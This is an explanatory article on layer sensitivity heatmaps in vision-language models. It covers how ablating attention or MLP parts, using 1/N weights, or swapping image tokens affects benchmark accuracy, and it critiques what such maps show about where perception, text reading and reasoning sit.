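# Layer sensitivity heatmaps in vision-language models: what they show about where a capability sits

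## The layers of a vision-language model and what it means to locate a capability in them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Most of its computation happens in a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, that share one design. A layer sensitivity heatmap is a grid with tasks along one axis and layers along the other. Each cell shows how much the model's accuracy on one task changes when researchers disable or alter one layer. Researchers have interpreted these grids as maps of where an ability, such as reading text in a photograph, sits in the network.

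A trustworthy map would help explain how a network divides up its work, since nobody designed that division by hand. Engineers could use the map to decide where to attempt a repair when the model misreads something, and developers could use it to save computation on layers that a task doesn't need.

Whether a heatmap is a map in this sense depends on what a layer does and what it means for an ability to be located in one. The following example illustrates both. A user gives a VLM a photograph of a Paris street sign that reads "Rue de Rivoli" and asks for the street's name, with four options: A, Rue de Rivoli; B, Rue de Richelieu; C, Rue de Rennes; D, Rue Royale.

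### From the photograph to the answer

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a typical VLM as having an image encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, uses images of 896 by 896 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, so 256 vectors represent the whole image.

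Each of those 256 covers a square 56 pixels wide, although the encoder has mixed in some information from elsewhere in the picture. If the street sign is 110 pixels wide, its whole name has to fit into two or three columns of the grid. No change to a later layer can recover lettering that the encoder loses at this stage. The heatmaps do not cover the encoder. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of them, all made without changing the image encoder.

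The compression varies from model to model. LLaVA, an early and much-studied open VLM, represents each image with 576 vectors (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2024). In the Qwen3-VL family, a small network merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

The projector then converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector is a single learned matrix $W$:

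$$H = W \cdot Z$$

Here $Z$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H$ holds vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. Both versions output vectors called image tokens, so the language model can process a piece of the street sign in the same way as a word.

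The question goes through a simpler conversion. A tokenizer splits it into text tokens, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The model places the image tokens first and the text tokens after them, in one sequence:

$$[v_1, \dots, v_N, t_1, \dots, t_M]$$

This sequence enters the language backbone, the stack of layers where nearly all the interventions on a heatmap take place. LLaVA-Next, one of the models that Liu and colleagues mapped, has 32 of these layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position of the sequence by one more matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "A" gets the highest probability.

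In models of this kind, a position can draw information from earlier positions but not later ones, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues explain in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The image tokens come before the question, so the question cannot influence them. Their vectors are identical at every layer whether the user asks for the name on the sign or its colour. The model therefore has to pick out the lettering at the text positions, when they draw information from the image tokens.

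Basu and colleagues distinguish a second family of VLMs, in which image information enters the language model through extra attention layers instead of through tokens in the input. Some newer models in LLaVA's own family also add image information after the input. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its image encoder and adds them to the vectors at the first three backbone layers, on top of the ordinary image tokens. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes related designs, including Granite Vision, which adds image features at seven points after the input. In these models, some of the street sign's detail arrives only after layer 1. An experimenter who skips layer 2 of Qwen3-VL also has to decide whether to remove the image features added at that layer's output.

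### What one layer does

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of the plainest kind), and it updates the vector at every position in two steps. Let $x_i^{\ell}$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified:

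$$x_i^{\text{mid},\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(x_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, x_i^{\ell-1})$$

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\text{mid},\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_i^{\text{mid},\ell})$$

Current models also rescale the vector before each part reads it, a step called normalisation, which the formulas leave out.

The attention part is a weighted sum over the current position and all earlier ones. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes

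$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine how much position $j$ contributes to position $i$, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it contributes. For example, at the word "street" in the question, a head might put most of its weight on the image tokens that cover the sign, which adds a transformed copy of their contents to the vector at "street".

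The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It could turn a vector that encodes a string of letters into one that encodes a street name, but only at a position that already holds information about the letters, because only attention moves information between positions.

Both steps add to the vector they read without overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

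### Why the model still runs with a part removed

Suppose a researcher sets every parameter in the attention part of layer 12 to zero. $W_V$ and $W_O$ are now zero, so the weighted sum is zero whatever the weights are, and the first step becomes

$$x_i^{\text{mid},12} = x_i^{11} + 0 = x_i^{11}$$

If a researcher zeroes the output of layer 12's attention part, the MLP part still runs, on a vector that lacks the attention part's contribution. If the researcher skips the whole layer, the MLP's contribution disappears as well, and layer 13 receives exactly what layer 12 received. Without the step that adds each part's output to its input, the output would replace the input. Zeroing one part would then send the same vector of zeros onward for every photograph, and the model would give the same answer for a street sign and a dog.

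Writing out all the additions shows how little goes missing. For a backbone of 32 layers, the vector that finally yields the answer is

$$x_i^{32} = x_i^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} \left( \text{Attn}_i^{\ell} + \text{MLP}_i^{\ell} \right)$$

which is a sum of 65 vectors, and zeroing one attention part deletes one of them. Ferrando and colleagues offer a second way to see the same thing, with a toy model of just two parts, $P$ and $Q$, both linear. Its output is

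$$x + P(x) + Q(x) + Q(P(x))$$

so the input reaches the output by four routes: directly, through $P$, through $Q$, and through both in turn. Take $P$ away and two routes survive.

Removing a layer has wider effects than these sums suggest. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that every later part of the model applies non-linear functions to the changed stream. Deleting layer 12's contribution therefore also changes the contributions of layers 13 to 32. If the model now answers "Rue de Richelieu", the error may come from losing what layer 12 supplied, or just as well from how the later layers handled an input unlike anything they met in training. The additive design ensures that the altered model will still produce an answer, but not that the answer will be good.

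### Sub-tasks, and what one question is worth

Researchers need many questions of the same kind to fill one cell of a heatmap, and they take them from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark usually groups its questions by subject or skill, and each group is a sub-task with its own accuracy. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) has about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects. *SEED-Bench* (2023) has 19,000 multiple-choice questions in 12 groups, called evaluation dimensions. Its successor, *SEED-Bench-2* (2023), has 27 dimensions, including Text Recognition, where the question about the Rue de Rivoli street sign would belong.

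The evaluation software extracts the option the model chose and marks it right or wrong, so accuracy on a sub-task of $n$ questions moves in steps of $100/n$ percentage points. The validation part of MMMU has 900 questions, according to *Re-ranking Reasoning Context with Tree Search Makes Large Vision-Language Models Stronger* (2025). That is an average of 30 per subject, at which one question changes accuracy by 3.3 points. The test part has 10,500 questions, an average of 350 per subject, which reduces the step to about 0.3 points. The layer sensitivity score in a heatmap cell is the difference between two such accuracies on the same questions, so it moves in the same steps.

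A step in the score is also a poor measure of how much the model has changed. Suppose the intact model gives option A a probability of 0.90, and zeroing a layer cuts this to 0.50. The answer is still A, so the score does not change. If the intact model had instead given A 0.36 and B 0.35, a trivial disturbance could have switched the answer to B, losing the question if A were correct or gaining it if B were.

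To answer the street sign question correctly, the model has to read the sign and then, because of the question's format, match what it read to the letter A. A layer that served only the matching would look on a heatmap like a layer that serves reading.

### Four meanings of "in layer 12"

If zeroing layer 12 lowers accuracy on text recognition, someone might conclude that the model's knowledge of how to read signs is in layer 12. That conclusion could mean several things, and the field's vocabulary does little to distinguish them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses "knowledge localisation" both for finding where a piece of knowledge is easiest to decode and for finding where it has the most causal influence.

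It could mean that the weights of layer 12 store the knowledge. Basu and colleagues call this information storage, meaning that the model's parameters hold facts from the training data. Because the weights are the same for every photograph, they can store only what the model brings to the picture, such as the shapes of letters or the meaning of *rue*, and not the words on this particular sign. If the question were which city the street is in, the stored knowledge would also include the fact that the Rue de Rivoli is in Paris. MLP parts are the usual candidates for such storage because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, the columns of an MLP's first matrix can act as detectors for patterns in the incoming vector. Each detector that fires adds a matching row of the second matrix to the stream, much as a key retrieves an entry. But *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) warns that a layer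 may help to retrieve a memory without storing all of it.

Someone else might mean that an observer can read the name of the street from layer 12's activations, the vectors present at that layer while the model processes this photograph. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from many photographs to predict, say, the name on the sign. A successful probe shows that the information is present at layer 12, but not that layer 12 put it there or that the model uses it. An earlier layer may have added the information, since whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays until a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues note. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a network merely represents from information that its later computations use. For example, the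 vectors at layer 12 may well encode that the sign is blue, even though the model doesn't use the color to answer "Rue de Rivoli".

A third reading is that the attention part of layer 12 carries information about the lettering from the image tokens to the text positions. This is more specific than saying that the information passes through layer 12, which is true of every layer because the stream carries everything forward. One or more layers must carry the information between positions, because the answer comes from the last position and attention is the only link between positions. Basu and colleagues call this information transfer. Zhang and colleagues study it by attention knockout, which blocks chosen positions from drawing on others at chosen layers and leaves the rest of the computation in place. A layer could do all of the transfer even if its weights held nothing about letters or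 about Paris.

The sentence could also mean only that the answer depends on layer 12, so that altering the layer makes the model get more signs wrong. A heatmap tests this claim directly, and the claim can be true whether or not any of the others are. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does). Zeroing layer 12 would lower the score if the layer fetched the lettering from the image tokens, assembled letters into a name, or matched the name to option A. It would also lower the score if the layer did nothing specific to signs and only kept the vectors in a range that layers 13 to 32 can work with.

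## How a sensitivity heatmap is made

To obtain a layer sensitivity score, a researcher runs the unaltered model on a task, alters one layer, runs the task again and subtracts the first accuracy from the second. For task $\mathcal{T}$ and layer $i$, Liu and colleagues define the score as

$$v_i^{(\mathcal{T})} = \text{Acc}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\text{altered}}^{(i)}, \mathcal{T}\big) - \text{Acc}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\text{base}}, \mathcal{T}\big)$$

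Suppose a model answers 70% of text-recognition questions correctly, and 58% after a researcher zeroes the attention part of layer 12. The score is the change in accuracy, −12 percentage points. A negative score suggests that the layer helps with the task, because the model did worse without the layer's usual contribution. A positive score means that the model did better, and Liu and colleagues then call the layer interfering for that task. On their heatmaps, losses are blue and gains are red.

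One task's scores across all $L$ layers form its task-layer interaction vector:

$$\mathbf{v}^{(\mathcal{T})} = \big(v_1^{(\mathcal{T})}, v_2^{(\mathcal{T})}, \dots, v_L^{(\mathcal{T})}\big)$$

A heatmap is a stack of these vectors, one row per task.

### A small grid, worked through

Take an invented model with four layers and three invented tasks, all with four answer options per question. The procedure has five steps:

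1. Fix the questions, the prompt and the rule for marking answers.
2. Run the unaltered model on every task to get the baselines.
3. Alter layer 1 and run every task again.
4. Restore layer 1, alter layer 2, and so on through the stack.
5. Subtract each task's baseline from each of its altered accuracies.

The table gives the number of correct answers, with the score in percentage points in brackets.

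| Task | Unaltered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition (40 questions) | 30 | 12 (−45) | 22 (−20) | 30 (0) | 29 (−2.5) |
| Counting (50 questions) | 25 | 13 (−24) | 20 (−10) | 26 (+2) | 24 (−2) |
| Geography (25 questions) | 10 | 7 (−12) | 10 (0) | 9 (−4) | 12 (+8) |

With layer 4 altered, the model gets 12 of 25 geography questions right, or 48%. The baseline is 40%, so the score is +8 and layer 4 counts as interfering for geography. This is a net gain of only two questions. Altering the layer may have corrected two answers and spoiled none, or corrected six and spoiled four. Because scores are net figures, the zero for text recognition at layer 3 doesn't show that the layer has no effect on the answers.

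The drops in the layer 1 column are also a poor measure of how much more text recognition depends on this layer than geography does (−45 against −12). Guessing alone would give 25%, and the altered model scores 30%, 26% and 28% on the three tasks, so all three have lost most of what the model could do beyond guessing. Text recognition lost more points because it started from a higher score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Bring Reason to Vision*. When they disabled parts of LLaVA-Next, accuracy fell by up to 25 points on general visual questions but only 10 on mathematical ones, which they thought was because the model was already weak at mathematics. It had originally scored 51.7% on the general questions and 25.4% on the mathematical ones.

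Correlating whole rows avoids some of this problem, because the rows' overall scale doesn't affect the result. The Pearson correlation between the rows for text recognition and counting is 0.996, while the correlation between text recognition and geography is 0.74. Liu and colleagues use one minus this correlation as the distance between tasks, and group tasks whose rows are close together. However, a correlation can depend heavily on one column. Without layer 1, the correlation between text recognition and geography drops from 0.74 to 0.08.

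The invented grid takes 15 runs, because each of the three tasks is run on four altered models and one unaltered model. A 32-layer backbone needs 33 runs per task. On the 900 validation questions of MMMU, a single heatmap therefore requires 29,700 answers.

### The maps of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to three families of open models: LLaVA-Next with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL with 2 billion, and InternVL2, whose heatmaps come from a 40-billion-parameter version. Besides MMMU and SEED-Bench they used four benchmarks:

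- MMStar, with 250 questions for each of six abilities
- MMBench, with 2,974 questions on perception and reasoning
- ScienceQA, drawn from school science courses
- MathVista, which sets mathematical problems about figures and charts

Together these benchmarks supply nearly 100 tasks. The heatmaps for MathVista, SEED-Bench and ScienceQA cover only LLaVA-Next, so a pattern that appears only in them has been shown for only one model. A single question changes an MMStar score by 0.4 points but changes the score for an average MMMU subject by 3.3 points, so two cells of the same colour can be based on very different amounts of evidence.

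Liu and colleagues altered only the attention part of each layer. They left the image encoder alone because they suspected that interference arises in the language backbone. On their project page, they present the gains as direct evidence that the backbone, rather than the encoder, is the main source of interference. The experiment can't support that comparison because it never altered the encoder.

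In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues zeroed attention in one layer of LLaVA-Next at a time and tested the model on MMMU. For 54.1% of tasks, zeroing the right layer raised accuracy by more than 5%. For Qwen-VL, the share was 75.6%.

The paper does not define the 5%, which could mean five percentage points or a twentieth of the baseline accuracy. Percentage points are more likely, because the formula for the score is a plain difference, and the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 31.0% to 41.4% as a 10.4% improvement, where a relative figure would be about 34%. However, the heatmap's caption uses the term "percentage change", which suggests a relative figure.

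Whether the threshold is absolute or relative matters because each MMMU subject has only 30 questions. A gain of more than five percentage points requires at least two more correct answers, while a relative gain of more than 5% requires only one if the unaltered model gets fewer than 20 right. In either case, each task is tested at 32 layers, so a gain is more likely to appear by chance than in a single comparison.

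The tasks behind the 54.1% figure can't be MMMU's 30 subjects alone, since 16 of 30 is 53.3% and 17 of 30 is 56.7%. Liu and colleagues also treat broader groupings within MMMU, such as Tech & Engineering, as tasks. If the 54.1% includes them, some questions count twice, once in their subject and once in the broader group.

### What each intervention removes

Liu and colleagues describe their intervention as bypassing a layer, but it zeroes only the attention part, so the MLP part still runs. In the street sign example, the word "street" could not receive information about the lettering from the image tokens at layer 12, but it still could at layers 11 and 13.

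Layer skipping removes both the attention and MLP parts of a layer, so you can't tell from a fall in accuracy which one mattered. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, which Liu and colleagues name as an inspiration, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) deleted one attention or MLP part at a time and passed its input on unchanged. For an attention part, this has the same effect as zeroing its weights.

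Zeroing and skipping also delete anything that a part adds to every input alike. Suppose the attention part of layer 12 adds nearly the same vector for every photograph, and later layers depend on it. Zeroing that part would worsen the model's answers even if it carried no information about the sign. Mean patching avoids this problem by replacing the part's output on a new question with its average output over many examples. This removes whatever was specific to the photograph while keeping the constant contribution. The researcher does have to choose which examples to average over.

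Liu and colleagues also tried "mean replacement", which sets every weight in a matrix to the average of that matrix's weights. Despite the similar name, it changes parameters, while mean patching changes activations. Token swapping, which replaces the image tokens at a chosen layer with those from another picture, also changes activations.

Random noise is the harshest of these changes. When Liu and colleagues filled a layer with random weights, LLaVA-Next answered a geometry question with unrelated word fragments in several scripts. When they set the weights to zero instead, it wrote a normal reply to the same question. This is probably because zeroed weights add nothing to the stream, while random weights add a vector unlike any that the later layers received in training. A heatmap made with noise would mostly show the resulting breakdown.

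Chen and colleagues replaced a layer's parameters, one attention or MLP part at a time, with those of LLaMA, the language model from which LLaVA-Next's backbone was trained. This undoes what the training on images changed in that part and leaves the rest of its function in place. The resulting score therefore has a different meaning from a score for zeroing. If a part is vital but hardly changed during that training, swapping its parameters would barely affect accuracy, while zeroing them would severely reduce it. In a second comparison, they took a LLaVA-Next that they had merged with a mathematics model and restored the original LLaVA-Next's parameters to see where the merge had added something.

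A score from any kind of removal also reflects how the rest of the network reacts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares two measures of importance for every attention and MLP part of Chinchilla 7B, a text-only model: the part's direct contribution to the final word scores in the intact model, and the effect of removing the part. For most prompts and layers, the effect of removal was smaller than the direct contribution, although it would be expected to be at least as large because removal also disturbs everything downstream. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers. Both results arose because later parts changed their outputs in ways that offset the loss.

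### Why weights of 1/N come close to zeroing

Liu and colleagues made a second set of heatmaps by setting every weight in a layer's attention matrices to $1/N$, where $N$ is the size of the matrix's first dimension. The method comes from Chen and colleagues, who describe it as adding significant noise that effectively disables the part. The following derivation suggests that the effect is much milder than that of noise, though it relies on algebra and measurements from other models, not on a direct test in a VLM.

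Take a square matrix $W$ with every entry equal to $1/N$, and an input vector $x$ with $N$ coordinates. Coordinate $k$ of the output is

$$(xW)_k = \sum_{m=1}^{N} x_m \cdot \frac{1}{N} = \bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the input's coordinates. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $k$, so every output coordinate is the same number. An input of $(3, -1, -4, 2.4)$ has coordinates that sum to 0.4, and the output is $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. Everything else about the input is gone. (If the matrix isn't square, a fixed factor may multiply the mean, which leaves the argument intact.)

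An attention part applies two such matrices in a row to the content that it moves. The value matrix turns the vector at each position $j$ into copies of its mean $\bar{x}_j$. The attention weights then average these means over positions, and the output matrix takes the mean of identical numbers, which changes nothing. The part therefore adds

$$\Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \bar{x}_j\Big)\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

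to the stream at position $i$. Every position receives some multiple of the same all-ones vector, which is what Liu and colleagues mean when they call the output rank-one.

How much this disturbs the model depends on the size of the means. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that the mean of a vector's coordinates measures how far the vector points along the all-ones direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two, the vector made of $N$ copies of the mean has length

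$$\|x\| \cdot |\cos\theta|$$

Researchers passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models, including Llama-3-8B, and found that the hidden vectors on average have no component in the direction of the all-ones vector, because their positive and negative coordinates nearly cancel. Normalisation gives a vector of 4,096 coordinates a length of about 64. If that vector were at 89 degrees to the all-ones vector, the altered attention part would add a vector of length 1.1. At 90 degrees, it would add nothing.

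LLaVA-Next's backbone began as a Llama 3 model of this size, so setting its weights to $1/N$ probably has nearly the same effect as setting them to zero, though this may not hold at every layer. An average over a million tokens can hide individual tokens that deviate in either direction. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models on text, not image tokens, and Qwen2 was not among them. The attention part also receives a vector whose coordinates the model has rescaled individually, which can shift the mean.

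This weakens one of Liu and colleagues' arguments for their findings. Accuracies under zeroing and under $1/N$ weights correlate strongly on all six benchmarks, and they conclude that interfering layers are not an artefact of the method, since the two interventions are fundamentally different. If both interventions barely change the stream, we would expect their results to agree whether or not the gains mean anything. Mean replacement wouldn't be a much more independent test, because it also fills a matrix with a single repeated number and so also outputs multiples of the all-ones vector. Layer skipping, mean patching or using parameters from another model would be a stronger check.

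### What happens when the MLP part is altered

Liu and colleagues give two accounts of why they restricted themselves to attention. In the main text, they write that zeroing the MLP part of even a single layer leads to "catastrophic performance degradation" and often to incoherent output. In their supplementary experiments, however, the damage depends on the layer. Accuracy collapses when they alter the MLP part of an early layer or the final one, but altering it in a middle layer usually does little damage.

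Their plots show how far scores collapse on MMStar's six abilities. In the early layers, the largest losses range from 22 points for science and technology to 48 points for coarse perception, which covers the overall content of an image. At the final layer, losses range from 11 points for mathematics to 28 for fine-grained perception. The unaltered model answers roughly two thirds of the coarse perception questions correctly, so a loss of 48 points leaves it below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that does worse than guessing has probably stopped giving usable answers, in which case its score is a poor measure of perception.

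Between these extremes, most changes are small and no layer yields a clear gain. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to concentrate on attention, where gains do appear. That is reasonable for studying gains, but it means their heatmaps cover only the half of each layer they chose partly because it produces red cells. A layer that looks harmless or harmful on these maps may behave quite differently as a whole.

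Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi had found a similar split in Llama-3-8B using only text. Across six benchmarks, removing the attention part of the first layer, or the MLP part of either the first or second layer, often reduced the model to guessing. The average loss from removing one of these three parts was 29.3%, against 1.6% for the other parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these early parts turn the raw word vectors into a form that every later layer needs. If so, the collapse at LLaVA-Next's early MLP parts may have little to do with vision. One of the three critical parts in Llama-3-8B is an attention part, so this kind of sensitivity isn't limited to MLPs.

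### How the scoring of answers changes the map

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers one at a time from two text-only models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. They kept the intervention and the questions the same and varied only the scoring method. Two of the three methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so it doesn't have to generate text. In the third, the model generates text until it reaches an answer.

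Both models scored worse on probabilities mainly when their earliest layers were removed, but the accuracy of their generated answers also dropped substantially when middle or deep layers were removed. A researcher who measured only probabilities might conclude that most of the network is unnecessary for this benchmark.

Song and colleagues take the difference as a sign that multi-step reasoning needs the network's full depth. It may simply be that free-form generation offers more ways to fail. A damaged model may assign the highest probability to the right option and still generate text that rambles, repeats itself or never states a choice.

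In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three text-only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral), then had the models write solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval+), and summaries of news articles (XSUM). Removing certain layers sharply reduced accuracy in mathematics and programming, and the location of those layers differed between models and tasks. Summarisation hardly changed, except when removing a layer damaged the model's writing in general.

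Part of this contrast may come from the marking, since a single wrong digit makes a mathematics answer wrong, while a clumsy phrase barely lowers a summary's score. But bad writing does not explain the drops in mathematics and programming scores. Shrestha and colleagues measured how repetitive the models' text became and found that it stayed largely intact near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama. When layer 24 was removed from Mistral, repetition rose steeply but task performance held up, because the model gave a valid answer and then kept writing.

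The errors were quite specific. One damaged model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day, but gave the product as 364 instead of 192. When Qwen lost layer 23, it made many more mistakes matching parentheses in its code. To test arithmetic without extended writing, Shrestha and colleagues posed 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether the model gave the correct digit the highest probability. Llama's accuracy still dropped substantially when they removed layers near the middle.

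So generation can't be the only reason middle layers matter. The shape of a map depends on the task as well as on the marking. The arithmetic test uses probabilities, as two of Song and colleagues' marking methods do, yet it shows damage in the middle of the network that those methods mostly missed on MMLU. Song and colleagues saw a milder version of this on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, where marking by probabilities still showed losses extending into the middle layers.

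The method used for the VLM heatmaps falls between these. Liu and colleagues let the model write a reply, and software then extracts the option the model chose, except on MathVista, where the software compares the reply with a reference answer. In the sample replies they print, LLaVA-Next usually names its option in the first sentence and explains afterwards, if at all, so the first few words tend to determine the score. A layer the model needs only to keep a long calculation on track could therefore look dispensable on such a map.

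## Where perception, text reading and reasoning appear on the maps

Researchers who map VLMs often conclude that perception happens in early layers and reasoning in late ones. Text reading fits this pattern less well, since some studies place it near the input and others near the output. The studies used different models and did different things to each layer, and both affect where an ability seems to sit. Layer numbers below start at 0, as in most of these studies, so a 28-layer backbone has layers 0 to 27.

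### Three comparisons on one model

Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-Next on MathVista's general and mathematical questions and argued that perception occurs in early layers and reasoning in late ones. They assumed that the general questions mainly test perception and recall of world knowledge, and that the mathematical questions test perception and reasoning. A layer that matters for the general questions could therefore be involved in either perception or recall.

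In the first test, LLaMA's original parameters were put back one part at a time. Accuracy on general questions fell most when the early layers were restored, while accuracy on mathematical questions improved. The paper concludes that training on images had strengthened the model's perception, mostly in the early layers, and weakened its reasoning somewhat.

The second test started from a merged model. Chen and colleagues averaged LLaVA-Next's backbone with a LLaMA model that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems. Let $\tau_{\text{image}}$ be the change that image training made to LLaMA's parameters, and $\tau_{\text{maths}}$ the change that mathematics training made. The merged model is

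$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{LLaMA}} + 0.9\,\tau_{\text{image}} + 0.1\,\tau_{\text{maths}}$$

One such merge raised accuracy on the mathematical questions from 25.4% to 28.9% and lowered it on the general ones from 51.7% to 48.7%. Chen and colleagues then restored LLaVA-Next's own parameters, again one part at a time, and mathematical accuracy fell mainly when they restored later layers. It isn't clear how late these layers are, because the main text refers to "the later five or more layers", but a figure caption says the significant drop starts at layer 5, which would include most of a 32-layer backbone.

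Subtracting LLaVA-Next's parameters, $\theta_{\text{LLaMA}} + \tau_{\text{image}}$, from the merged ones shows what this test removes:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{LLaVA}} = 0.1\,(\tau_{\text{maths}} - \tau_{\text{image}})$$

Restoring a layer removes a tenth of what mathematics training changed there and puts back the tenth of the image training that the merge had removed. The test therefore locates an ability that the merge added, and provides little information about the reasoning LLaVA-Next already had. Much of the added ability seems to consist of writing out more steps. After the merge, answers to geometry and algebra problems were more than two and a half times as long as before.

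In the third test, Chen and colleagues set all the weights of a part to $1/N$, which for attention probably comes close to zeroing it. Early-to-middle layers mattered most for both kinds of question, and the contrast between early perception and late reasoning disappeared. Chen and colleagues point out that a model has to perceive a figure before it can reason about it. If so, disabling a layer that serves only perception will also lower the mathematical score, so a test that disables whole parts can't isolate reasoning by using mathematical questions about images.

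They also applied the $1/N$ test to the merged model, where disabling almost any layer lowered mathematical accuracy by more than it had in the original. They took this to mean that the merge had spread reasoning through all the layers. A simpler explanation is that the merged model started with higher mathematical accuracy, so it had further to fall.

These results are compatible because the first two tests show where training or merging made a difference, while the third shows which layers the model needs, whatever they contribute. "Perception is in the early layers" fairly summarizes the first test only if it means that the improvement from image training is in those layers.

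### Swapping image tokens one layer at a time

Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, changed the image information available at one layer without changing the model's parameters. While a VLM generates an answer, it stores vectors for each layer in a KV cache, which it uses to let new tokens attend to earlier ones. Shi and colleagues replaced the image vectors in one layer's cache with the corresponding vectors from another picture. All other layers kept the vectors from the original picture.

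They built pairs of images that differed in one respect and recorded how often a swap changed the answer. They tested four abilities:

- **Text reading:** each picture showed a different word on a blank background. Any change in the model's output text counted.
- **Counting:** the pictures contained different numbers of an object. Any change in the predicted number counted.
- **Grounding** (marking where an object is): the same object appeared in different places. A change counted only if the predicted box overlapped the object's position in the other picture by more than half, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
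- **Recognition:** one picture contained an object and the other was blank. A change counted if the model said that the object was absent.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, recognition was most sensitive to swaps in roughly layers 0 to 10, though swaps in almost all the other layers had some effect. Counting peaked near layer 12, where swaps changed 87.4% of answers. Grounding peaked at layer 18 with 100%, and text reading at layer 22 with 92.8%.

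The percentages aren't directly comparable across abilities because the scoring rules differ. For text reading and counting, a swap could be scored as a change even if it only confused the model. For grounding, the answer had to match the other picture, so the 100% result is strong evidence that the model takes an object's position from the image tokens at layer 18.

Shi and colleagues describe each ability as occupying only two or three layers, but they place the peak for counting near layer 12 in one passage and confine counting to layers 14 to 16 in another. When they later selected every layer with a non-zero change rate for counting, they got 12 of the 28 layers, 10 to 17 and 20 to 23. The peaks may be sharp, but counting draws on the image across many more than two or three layers.

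In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) tested which layers could repair a wrong answer. They edited a single property of a photograph, such as an object's colour, and kept the cases where the edit turned a correct answer into a wrong one. While the model processed the edited photograph, they replaced the vectors at one layer with those from the original and measured how far the correct answer's score recovered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, objects mattered most around layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relations between objects around layers 9 to 15. This supports the idea that models identify objects before the relations between them.

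### Dropping image tokens from a layer onwards

Ordinary benchmark questions don't come in matched pairs, so Shi and colleagues needed another method. Removing the image tokens at one layer usually had too small an effect to measure, so they removed the tokens from a chosen layer and every layer after it. The table gives accuracy on OCRBench, which tests text reading, and on MMMU, which has college-level questions. Brackets show the number of final layers without image tokens.

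| Model and benchmark | Unaltered | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, OCRBench | 33.0 | 31.7 (8) | 10.1 (16) | 3.7 (20) | 1.9 (24) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMMU | 34.7 | 34.4 (8) | 34.3 (16) | 35.2 (20) | 33.9 (24) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, OCRBench | 33.5 | 31.2 (8) | 6.7 (16) | 2.2 (20) | 2.1 (24) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, MMMU | 35.4 | 35.8 (8) | 35.4 (16) | 37.2 (20) | 34.6 (24) |
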